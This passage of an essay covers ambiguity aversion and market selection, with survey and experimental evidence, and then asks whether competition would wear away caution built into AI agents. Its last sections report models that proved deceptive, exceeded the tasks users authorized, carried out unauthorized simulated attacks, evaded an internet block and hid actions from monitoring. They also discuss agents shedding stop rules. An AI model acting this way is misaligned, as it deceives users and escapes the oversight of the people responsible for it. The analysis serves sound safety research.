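Small bets reveal a person's absolute ambiguity aversion, which must be multiplied by the value of his whole plan to give his relative ambiguity aversion. If a student's future consumption is worth 1,000 times the average prize, and if we ignore the curvature of his utility, his relative coefficient is about 530 instead of 0.53.

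Such a trader would probably lose. When a plan's value differs only slightly between models, a trader with a constant coefficient ρ gains if

ρ < 1/κ,

where κ is the share of the variance across models that next period's state explains. In the earlier example κ was 0.36, so the limit would be about 2.8. A trader with a coefficient of 530 could gain only if κ were below 0.2 percent, meaning that the harvest revealed almost nothing about which model was right.

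People may also judge each small gamble separately from the rest of their lives. In that case, 0.53 describes how they treat small gambles, and their attitude to a lifetime's consumption remains unknown. The experiment is evidence for decreasing absolute aversion over small stakes, but it can't show whether people meet the condition for dominance.

Many models of asset prices assume a relative risk aversion above one, which gives consuming nothing a utility of minus infinity. The dominance theorem requires this utility to be zero, so a coefficient of ambiguity aversion taken from one of these models cannot be compared directly with the bound.

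### Attitudes outside the laboratory

Students and climate negotiators may not be typical investors. *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2021) studied 2,177 people who handle their household's finances, drawn from a representative panel of Dutch households. In six surveys between November 2018 and May 2021, respondents could try to win €20 by betting either on an event in the Dutch stock market, such as a gain of more than 10 percent in six months, or on a wheel of fortune with a known chance of winning. The survey adjusted the wheel's chance of winning to narrow down the point at which the respondent considered the two bets equally good.

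On average, the known chances for an event and its opposite added up to less than one, a sign of ambiguity aversion. But the median respondent disliked ambiguity when an event was likely and sought it when the event was unlikely. He treated an event he thought 75 percent likely as though it had a known chance of 57 percent, and one he thought 25 percent likely as though it had a known chance of 37 percent. Von Gaudecker and colleagues call this weak response to changes in probability "ambiguity-induced insensitivity."

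The respondents fell into four groups. The table shows the known chance that members of each group would consider as good as an ambiguous event, based on the group's average attitudes.

| Group | Share of sample | Event he thinks 25% likely | Event he thinks 50% likely | Event he thinks 75% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly neutral | 30% | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| Ambiguity-averse | 27% | 28% | 35% | 42% |
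| Ambiguity-seeking | 23% | 46% | 55% | 64% |
| Erratic | 20% | 33% | 46% | 59% |

The ambiguity-averse group most closely resembles the traders in the theorems. If its average member cared about ambiguity but not risk, and thought an event 50 percent likely, he would buy a security on that event at prices below 0.35, sell it at prices above 0.65, and not trade in between. A maxmin trader whose probabilities for the event ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 would do the same.

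Yet even this group slightly overvalues unlikely events, which neither the maxmin rule nor the smooth rule allows. A maxmin trader whose set includes his best estimate never values a bet at more than that estimate implies. The same is true of a smooth trader, because φ is concave.

This difference could matter more for survival than the aversion itself. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.25, there is no aggregate risk, and accurate traders have set the price at 0.25. A maxmin trader whose set includes 0.25 does not trade and loses nothing. The median respondent, even if he knew the chance was about 25 percent, would buy the security as though the chance were 37 percent. With logarithmic utility and a small share of the market, he would lose about 0.034 per bet, and his relative wealth would fall by a factor of 100 in about 136 bets. Most theorems about ambiguity aversion do not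 account for this loss.

Ordinary mistakes also contribute to the overvaluation. Between 1999 and 2019, the Dutch index rose by more than 10 percent in 24 percent of six-month periods. The respondents' average guess was 31 percent, and on average they treated the event as if it had a known 36 percent chance.

The theorems also assume that a trader's attitude stays the same over time. Estimates for the same person varied from one survey to the next, with correlations of only 0.25 for ambiguity aversion and 0.36 for insensitivity. Much of this variation appears to be noise, because after a correction for measurement error, the earlier estimates predicted the later ones almost one for one. The attitudes therefore appear to persist over two and a half years, though some of the theorems concern centuries. Ambiguity aversion also carried over from the stock market to bets on the next winter's temperature,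 while insensitivity carried over only in part.

Some people's choices fit none of these rules. In a typical survey, 55 percent of respondents at least once valued an event less than a narrower event contained in it. The erratic group did this about twice as often as the others. A market model with only expected-utility and ambiguity-averse traders therefore leaves out about a fifth of this sample.

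### Whether cautious traders move prices

Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2006), in *Ambiguity and Asset Prices*, ran a market experiment based on Ellsberg's three-color urn. In each of seven sessions, 24 to 29 people traded three Arrow securities, X, Y and Z, over at least eight periods. Each security paid if a ball of its color was drawn. The traders knew how many of the 18 balls matched one security but not how the rest were divided between the other two. The experimenters did not return balls to the urn after a draw, which made it hard to learn its composition.

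To predict what would happen, Bossaerts and colleagues used a rule that generalizes maxmin. A trader gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. When α is above one half, he holds equal numbers of the two ambiguous securities as long as the ratio of their prices lies between

(1 − α)/α and α/(1 − α).

A trader who holds equal numbers of the securities that pay on the two unknown colors receives the same amount whichever of those colors comes up. An ambiguity-averse trader with α = 0.75 holds equal numbers at any price ratio from one third to three. At α = 1, the pure maxmin rule, he does so at any positive prices. An expected-utility trader does so only if the price ratio equals the ratio of his probabilities for the two colors.

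These balanced traders force others to hold unbalanced portfolios. There were on average about 7.5 units of security Y and 2.5 of X per person. If X and Y are ambiguous and half of the traders hold 2.5 of each, the other half must hold 12.5 of Y and 2.5 of X. They will do so only if Y becomes cheaper relative to X. The balanced traders therefore affect the relative price of X and Y without betting on either color against the other.

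The experiment partly supports this. Many participants ended up with equal numbers of the two ambiguous securities, and the rest held more extreme portfolios than people did in sessions with known odds. If everyone maximizes expected utility with the same beliefs, the scarcest security should have the highest price relative to its probability. In four sessions, the scarcest security was the one with known odds, and in two of these the ranking did not hold. When the experimenters repeated one of those two sessions with the same supplies and draws but announced the contents of the urn, the ranking held.

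Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that differences in beliefs, rather than ambiguity aversion, could explain the prices, although those beliefs would have to change in just the right way as the supplies changed. They also repeated the experiment with known odds for only two of the seven sessions, using new participants.

Li, Ockenfels and Wilde (2021), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Price Formation and Trading Behavior*, compared trading under known and unknown odds more systematically. They divided 98 people in Frankfurt into 14 markets of seven. Participants traded an asset that paid out if a white ball was drawn from an urn with 40 white balls and 60 black ones. Participants in four markets knew these numbers, and those in the other ten did not. Each market with known odds had the same sequence of draws as one of the ambiguous markets, so luck in the draws could not explain differences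 within these pairs. Trading ran for 15 two-minute periods.

Li and colleagues converted all prices to the equivalent price of an asset that pays 100 if a white ball is drawn and pays 40 on average.

| Outcome | Effect of ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Price | 12.3 lower, or 16.3 lower in the matched pairs |
| Volatility of prices | No clear effect |
| Trades per period | 2.5 to 2.8 fewer |
| Gap between buying and selling offers | 6 to 7 percentage points wider |
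| Price relative to participants' own valuations | Lower |

The lower price is striking because people who knew nothing about the urn had reason to expect more white balls than it held. A Bayesian who thought every mixture equally likely would at first have valued the asset at 50 instead of 40.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The unadjusted gap between typical prices in the two kinds of market was only about 5. The larger figures come from regressions that adjust for participants' own valuations, which Li and colleagues estimated from each person's beliefs and attitudes to risk and ambiguity. The measured attitudes therefore don't account for all of the discount. In most ambiguous markets, the asset traded below the median participant's valuation.

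The wider gap between offers fits Dow and Werlang's range of prices without trade. But participants in Frankfurt could post limit orders, as they could in Bossaerts and colleagues' markets, so Greinecker and Kuzmics's objection applies. An expected-utility maximizer who thought that prices contain information about the odds could have placed the same orders. Nobody in the Frankfurt markets had private information about the urn, but a participant might have suspected that others knew more than he did. He had no reason to suspect this in the markets with known odds.

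Evidence from real markets can conflict with these results. Li and colleagues cite a study by Kostopoulos and others (2020), in which German retail investors logged in and traded more often when ambiguity rose. The study used the volatility of a volatility index to measure ambiguity. Li and colleagues compared a measure of this kind with the ambiguity in their participants' stated beliefs and found no relationship. Their test had only 30 observations from the ambiguous markets, each based on five short periods, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The result still gives some reason to doubt studies that rely on such measures.

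The two laboratory experiments support the claim that ambiguity-averse people can affect prices. They don't contradict Condie's result that maxmin traders have no long-run effect on prices under lasting aggregate risk, because that result applies after selection has shifted wealth away from those traders. Bossaerts and colleagues largely prevented selection by giving everyone new securities and cash each period. A cautious participant who gave up profits in one period had just as much influence on prices in the next.

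### Shareholding and wealth

In the Dutch survey, attitudes to ambiguity helped predict who owned shares and other risky assets. Only a fifth of respondents held any. The table compares the four groups, with assets and income adjusted for household size.

| Group | Average financial assets | Monthly income | Gap in ownership of risky assets | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly neutral | €55,000 | €2,500 | – | – |
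| Ambiguity-averse | €23,000 | €2,100 | −23 points | −8 points |
| Ambiguity-seeking | €39,000 | €2,200 | −10 points | −2 points |
| Erratic | €34,000 | €2,000 | −18 points | −5 points |

The gaps are in percentage points, relative to the nearly neutral group. The adjustment accounts for age, education, income, assets, numeracy and risk aversion, among other things. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found similar results in administrative records of people's assets. They cite earlier surveys by Dimmock and others (2016) and Anantanasuwong and others (2024) that also link attitudes to ambiguity with portfolios.

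Based on these averages, the ambiguity-averse group makes up 27 percent of the sample but owns about 16 percent of its financial assets. The nearly neutral group makes up 30 percent and owns about 43 percent. Since a trader's influence on prices depends on wealth, surveys that weight respondents equally are likely to overstate the importance of ambiguity aversion for prices.

Market selection against caution would produce this pattern, but it is probably not the main cause. Suppose risky assets earn 5 percentage points a year more than safe ones, and people who own risky assets hold 35 percent of their financial assets in them, the survey average. A 23-point gap in ownership would then cost the ambiguity-averse group about 0.4 percent of its assets a year. Over 30 years this adds up to a difference of about 13 percent, but the nearly neutral group has more than twice as much as the ambiguity-averse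 group.

Income explains the difference in wealth more easily. If the nearly neutral group saved a quarter of its extra €400 a month, it would build up the additional €32,000 in about 27 years, even without investment returns. Its members are also better educated and more numerate. Wealth might also influence attitudes, since people with little money may be less willing to bet on unknown odds.

The survey figures don't count against Guerdjikova and Sciubba's theorem either, because the theorem compares traders with the same information and patience, and the survey did not match people this way. The ambiguity-averse trader's advantage in the earlier harvest economy, with a discount factor of 0.96, was also far too small for any household survey to detect.

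### What a test of survival would require

None of these four studies measured whether cautious people lose their wealth to others. Bossaerts and colleagues' markets did involve some selection, since about three participants per session had to leave after their total earnings stayed negative for more than two periods in a row. However, the experimenters did not compare the attitudes of those who left with those of the people who stayed. In some of the Frankfurt markets, participants carried their cash and assets from one period to the next, so wealth could accumulate, but Li and colleagues studied prices and trading, not who became richer.

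Fifteen periods would be too few to show much in a single market. In the earlier example, one trader knows that the probability is 0.6 and the other believes it is 0.5. After 15 periods, the mistaken trader would still have a 39 percent chance of being ahead. An experimenter would need about 50 independent markets to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the traders at the usual significance level.

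The loss from caution would be harder to detect. The fully insured maxmin trader who looks only one period ahead loses about 0.004 per period in the harvest economy. With sessions of 15 periods, an experimenter would need about 250 markets to detect this, or 1,750 people in groups of seven. Longer sessions or computer-controlled rivals programmed with the true odds would reduce the number of people needed.

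For real households, the administrative records that von Gaudecker and colleagues matched to their survey are a more promising source. If researchers followed the same people's assets over many years, they could separate investment returns from saving. They could then see whether ambiguity-averse people earn lower returns, save more, or both, which is where the opposing theorems differ. But people choose their own jobs and investments, so researchers would also have to separate the effects of ambiguity aversion from those of education and income.

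## Whether competition would wear away caution built into AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built today on a language model, that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision. Developers can make an agent cautious, and some researchers argue that competition would favor less cautious rivals. The theorems on market selection are relevant to only part of that argument.

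### Three kinds of caution

"Caution" can mean three things here. An agent may be ambiguity-averse and turn down a contract whose odds it does not know. It may follow a rule to halt or ask a person before it goes beyond its instructions, however much it expects to gain. Or the developer may be cautious and delay or cancel a system that customers would buy.

Ambiguity aversion, stop rules and developers' restraint can each occur without the others. An agent that holds a single probability for every event may still need a signature for any order above $1 million, and an ambiguity-averse agent may ignore every limit on its authority. Condie's theorem and the dominance theorem of Guerdjikova and Sciubba concern only ambiguity aversion. Their models include no traders who ask permission and no companies that decide whether to release a product. If competition wears away stop rules or developers'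 restraint, it does so through a mechanism that these theorems don't describe.

### From traders to trading agents

The theorems describe people who live off their investments, so any conclusion about AI agents is an inference from them, not a proven result.

The most basic condition is that profits compound, as they do for an agent that trades its own account and keeps what it earns. Easley and colleagues note that algorithms already dominate trading on stock exchanges, and that online advertising auctions, where most bidders are algorithms, account for more than 1 percent of American GDP. But a bidding agent spends an advertiser's budget, so it cannot go broke in the way the theorems describe, although the advertiser may stop using it if it performs poorly.

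Saving is a bigger obstacle. Guerdjikova and Sciubba's ambiguity-averse trader takes over the market because his aversion makes him save more, but an AI agent seldom decides how much to save. Its owner may reinvest everything or withdraw a fixed share each month. The agent's aversion then still distorts its effective beliefs, but no extra saving makes up for the loss. The table uses the earlier plan, which is worth 1 under one model and 2 under another. It shows the agent's gain or loss per period relative to an expected-utility rival with the same information, assuming that an agent with a fixed payout divides its investments in proportion to its effective beliefs.

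| φ | Agent chooses its saving | Owner fixes the payout |
|---|---|---|
| log y | +0.038 | −0.020 |
| −1/y | +0.036 | −0.069 |
| −e^(−y) | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| 10y − y² | −0.014 | −0.004 |

Once the owner fixes the payout, every agent in the table loses. The agent whose φ is the logarithm falls behind by a factor of 100 in about 225 periods. Its owner could prevent this by withdrawing about 3 percent per period if the rival's owner withdraws 5 percent. The agent's survival would then depend on how much its owner saves rather than on how much the agent itself saves.

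Aversion to ambiguity can still help an agent with a badly chosen goal. Suppose a developer trains an agent to maximize its average profit, which makes it indifferent to risk. Securities on A and B each cost 0.5, and A has a probability of 0.6. An agent that knows this bets everything on A every time, and has about a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after ten bets. An agent with the same goal that followed the maxmin rule, with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, would keep its money. Pessimism protects reckless investors in much the same way in Datta and Sethi's economy.

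Condie's theorem also assumes that some rival knows the true probabilities or learns them. If most agents in a market run on the same few language models, they may make the same mistakes, and there may be no such rival. Shared models could also invalidate the assumption that each trader is small enough to ignore its own effect on prices. If ten thousand copies of one agent all bought at once, they would push up the price they pay.

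Lasting aggregate risk is easier to check because it depends on the market. Shares carry this risk because a recession hurts most companies at once, so a maxmin agent that stays out of shares gives up a premium for as long as it stays out. A contract on an election result usually doesn't carry it, because one trader's gain is another's loss, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring such contracts once accurate traders have set the price.

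### When an agent's models are wrong

Developers train agents on past data, and the world may change before or after release. Suppose an event occurred 70 percent of the time in an agent's training data, and a security on it costs 0.6. An agent that uses that figure and follows the Kelly rule gains about 0.022 in log-wealth per bet if the probability is still 70 percent, and loses about 0.067 if it has fallen to 50 percent. A maxmin agent that considers every probability from 0.5 to 0.7 does not bet and breaks even, so it does better than the Kelly agent if the probability has fallen to 50 percent for more than about a quarter of the bets.

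An expected-utility agent with well-judged doubts would do better than either, as in the earlier comparison of partial bets. If it knew that the odds had changed for a quarter of the bets, but not which ones, it would act on a probability of 0.65 and gain about 0.005 per bet. The case for the maxmin rule is strongest when nobody can estimate how often the odds change, which may be common for a new kind of agent in a market full of other new agents.

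### Selection by owners

An ambiguity-averse trader in the theorems loses influence because his wealth shrinks, but an AI agent can disappear while its account is still growing, because its owner may retune it, replace it or copy a rival's agent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases an argument on this kind of selection. Hendrycks points out that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that each generation resembles the last, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI agents differ in their goals and planning ability, developers base new versions on old ones, and companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones.

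Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is an agent's level of caution, the equation is

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄,

where w is the number of copies that an agent leaves in the next generation, w̄ is the average of w, and δ is the difference in caution between an agent and its copies. The covariance is negative if cautious agents leave fewer copies. The last term captures retuning.

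Suppose half of all agents are cautious, with z equal to 1 for cautious agents and 0 for the rest. Cautious agents leave 0.9 copies each on average and the others leave 1.1. The covariance is −0.05, so the cautious share falls from 50 to 45 percent. If owners also switch off the caution in a tenth of the cautious copies, the last term is −0.045 and the share falls to 40.5 percent. The market selection theorems fit the same equation if each trader counts in proportion to his wealth and w is the growth of that wealth. The last term is then zero, because traders in those theorems never change their attitude to ambiguity.

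Owners' decisions can reduce the share of cautious agents much faster than trading losses can. If a tenth of the remaining owners of cautious agents switch to another design each month, the cautious share falls by a factor of 100 in less than four years. A trader who makes one bet a month and loses 0.020 on each takes about 19 years to fall behind by the same factor.

Owners can also select the wrong agents because they judge them on short records. Suppose a cautious agent holds cash, while a bolder one earns 0.5 percent a month but has a 1 percent chance each month of losing 80 percent of its money. In the long run, the bold agent's wealth shrinks by about 1.1 percent a month, and at that rate it would fall to a hundredth of the cautious agent's wealth in about 34 years. But the bold agent has an 89 percent chance of avoiding such a loss in its first year. An owner who keeps whichever agent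 is richer after a year will therefore usually keep the bold one, even though it would eventually ruin him.

Owners choosing among AI agents don't necessarily select against caution. An owner can test an agent in a simulated crash and reject it before a real crash happens, which a market cannot do. Copying whatever was profitable can even favor caution, as it favored pessimists in Eichberger and Guerdjikova's model. The outcome depends on what owners measure and how long they wait before judging an agent.

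### Why rules might give way

Hendrycks is more concerned with rules than with attitudes to ambiguity. He imagines companies that give their agents goals along with "side-constraints" such as "don't break the law." Less responsible companies would weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law." He argues that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better because they have more options. An agent that can break the law may seldom do so, but it gains an advantage when breaking the law is useful and nobody notices.

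Real agents make mistakes, so a rule that removes dangerous options can help them, though it could not help an agent that always chose perfectly. Whether the owner benefits from the rule depends on who pays for the damage. Suppose an action earns the owner 1 unit and has a 1 percent chance of causing damage worth 200, and that asking a person first costs 0.1 and always prevents the damage. Asking is worthwhile overall because it avoids an expected loss of 2, but the owner gains from asking only if he would bear more than 5 percent of the damage. If he would bear less, competition favors owners who drop the requirement to ask, even if every agent predicts the damage correctly. Liability law might solve this problem by making owners bear more of the damage.

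Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could have beaten Deep Blue easily, but nobody could read its reasoning in the same way. Developers gave up transparency because the new method performed better, which shows that they will sacrifice a safety property for performance. This is weaker evidence about stop rules, because a developer can add or remove a stop rule without changing the underlying method, whereas transparency was part of the older method.

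Hendrycks describes the erosion scenario as speculative. He acknowledges that companies have some economic reasons to make models safe, and says that global coordination could prevent the competition that drives the process. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates his argument more briefly and adds that people may be unable to reverse the result once AIs are embedded in society.

### Would a capable agent remove its own caution?

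The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a different route to the same outcome. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced AI systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents, unless their designers explicitly counteract this tendency. In a talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he based this on the claim that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited, meaning it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles.

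Omohundro observed that markets and evolution act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that can rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove it, unless doing so took too many resources. If ambiguity aversion is such a weakness, a self-improving agent would remove it before losing any bets.

A careless maxmin agent could fall into such a trap with Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Suppose the agent owns a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow. It pays $1 to swap this for a ticket on black or yellow, because it knows that ticket's chance of winning. A referee then draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is not, the new ticket can pay only on black, and in the worst case the urn has no black balls. A ticket on red has at least a one-third chance of winning, so the agent pays another $1 to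 switch to it. Whatever the color, the agent's final ticket pays the same as its original one would have, but the agent has lost $1 if the ball is yellow and $2 if it is not.

The agent can avoid this trap and remain averse to ambiguity. If it foresees the second exchange, it can decline the first. It can also buy the "black or yellow" ticket and commit to keeping it. Under the recursive maxmin rule that Condie's traders follow, the agent would have preferred "red or yellow" from the start, because it values each ticket by first working out what the ticket would be worth to it after each possible announcement.

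In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined theorems that writers on AI safety had long cited as showing that an agent must maximize expected utility or else end up with something it considers worse than what it could have had. He found that none of them shows this. The best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not show that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited. "Dutch book" arguments do concern exploitation, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

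Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them if a dollar comes with the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. An agent with such gaps in its preferences might swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. He argues that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead, this policy prevents every such losing sequence of trades without making it act against its preferences.

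The remedy does not straightforwardly cover the traders in the survival theorems. Maxmin and smooth traders can rank any two plans, so their preferences are complete. They violate independence, an axiom that resembles Savage's sure-thing principle. Thornley notes that the best money-pump arguments for independence assume completeness, but these traders meet that assumption. They therefore have to rely on foresight, commitment or the recursive rule to avoid being money-pumped.

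Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, accepts that developers, market pressures and AI systems themselves will all push toward competence, but he doubts that this will eliminate every exploitable preference. Company boards survive in ruthless competition even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. A weakness matters only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. An adversary who fails to find a money pump can still use fraud, threats or a better understanding of the stock market.

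Bales also describes drawbacks to becoming immune. The agent could have put the same effort into learning more about finance, and maximizing expected utility exactly requires an unmanageable amount of computation unless the agent uses a coarse picture of the world. Changing an agent's preferences can also defeat its present purposes. If an ambiguity-averse agent built an expected-utility successor, for example, the successor would take gambles that the first agent considers bad. Omohundro himself expects AI systems to protect their goals. Whether a self-improving agent would keep its caution therefore depends on whether it values the caution itself or the caution gets in the way of something else it values.

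Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness, and suspects that an exploitation argument for it does succeed. Bales also keeps a weaker version of Omohundro's conclusion, which is that competition is likely to push agents closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious danger. A trading agent would therefore probably lose the habits that let others trick it in familiar markets, but might keep its caution about unfamiliar ones.

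But avoiding money pumps does not protect an agent's wealth. Condie's maxmin trader follows a consistent plan and nobody tricks him, yet he vanishes because he gives up the premium for bearing risk. An expected-utility trader with a wrong belief vanishes too. Whether Omohundro or his critics are right, an ambiguity-averse agent can lose out in a market, and maximizing expected utility does not guarantee survival.

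### Language models as traders

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed language-model agents for 50 days as they managed portfolios in the live stock market and in live prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events. Agents that did well in one market did not necessarily do well in the other. A model's score on LMArena, a general ranking of chatbots, did not reliably predict its returns either. The agents based their decisions on past prices, news and their own earlier allocations, and they behaved differently from one another under extreme conditions.

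*When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, an ongoing live test of AI agents trading shares and cryptocurrencies. It compares four designs: a simple single agent, two designs with different attitudes to risk, and one that reasons from a memory of past decisions. The designs ranged from aggressive to conservative, and the choice of design affected the results more than the choice of underlying language model.

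If an agent's trading style comes mostly from the software around the model, its owner can change that style without training a new model, so retuning should be cheap and fast. But if success in one market does not carry over to the next, an owner who copies last month's winner may gain little. In the Price equation, luck adds nothing to the covariance on average, no matter how eagerly owners copy lucky agents.

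Conservative trading is also a poor measure of ambiguity aversion. An agent may hold cash because it dislikes risk, because it expects prices to fall or because it was instructed to. To separate ambiguity aversion from these other reasons, researchers would need something like Ellsberg's comparison, in which the same agent bets at the same stakes on events with known and unknown odds. The Dutch household survey compared bets on the stock market with bets on a wheel of fortune, and researchers could ask language models almost the same questions.

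Fifty days is also far too short to reveal selection. Suppose a cautious agent gives up a premium of 5 percentage points a year. After 50 trading days it would be about 1 percent behind a bolder rival. If the difference between their daily returns had a standard deviation of 1 percent, chance alone would typically separate them by about 7 percent, and the cautious agent would still be ahead about 44 percent of the time. The theorems are also about traders who take wealth from one another, whereas an agent with a small account barely affects prices in a large market, and any money it loses goes mostly to outsiders.

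A closed market could test the theorems more directly. Language-model agents, some of them following the maxmin rule, would trade Arrow securities with one another for several hundred periods and keep their winnings. Experimenters could let the agents choose their own saving in half of the markets and fix the payout in the other half. If the saving effect works for AI agents as it does in Guerdjikova and Sciubba's model, mildly ambiguity-averse agents should do relatively better when they control their saving. But the advantage in a realistic economy is so small that the experimenters would need a plan whose value differs greatly between models, as in the table above.

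### Restraint by developers

No theorem covers a company that holds back a product, and the record so far is short. Two decisions in 2026 suggest opposite conclusions.

In February, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its policy on dangerous capabilities and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Hendrycks predicted, since the company tied its restraint to the position of its rivals. One would also expect it of a company that believed a unilateral pause would give the lead to someone less careful.

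In September, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model proved more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

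The details show how a stop rule can conflict with usefulness. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy" on difficult tasks but sometimes pressed on without asking permission. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its limits. An earlier release, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar pattern. In simulations, the UK government's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers. This is consistent with the erosion of stop rules, but greater skill could also explain it, since a weaker model may attempt fewer attacks because it can't carry them out.

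OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay in a competitive market, but the company may not have sacrificed profit by waiting. An agent that misreports its work is a worse product, and OpenAI could still offer its recently released GPT-6 Astra. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for slower development that month, and a company gives up less by waiting if it expects its rivals to wait too.

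OpenAI began a separate pause after September 20, when a research model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The company stopped that run about two and a half hours after its monitoring system raised the alarm, then suspended training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports the company's October 23 announcement that it had resumed training on October 1, after agents trying to break out of their restricted environments had found new flaws and OpenAI had fixed them. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, had meanwhile reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in its live systems, but the reviewers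 had not verified the repairs. Training restarted within eleven days of the incident, so the pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if restraint meant losing customers for a year.
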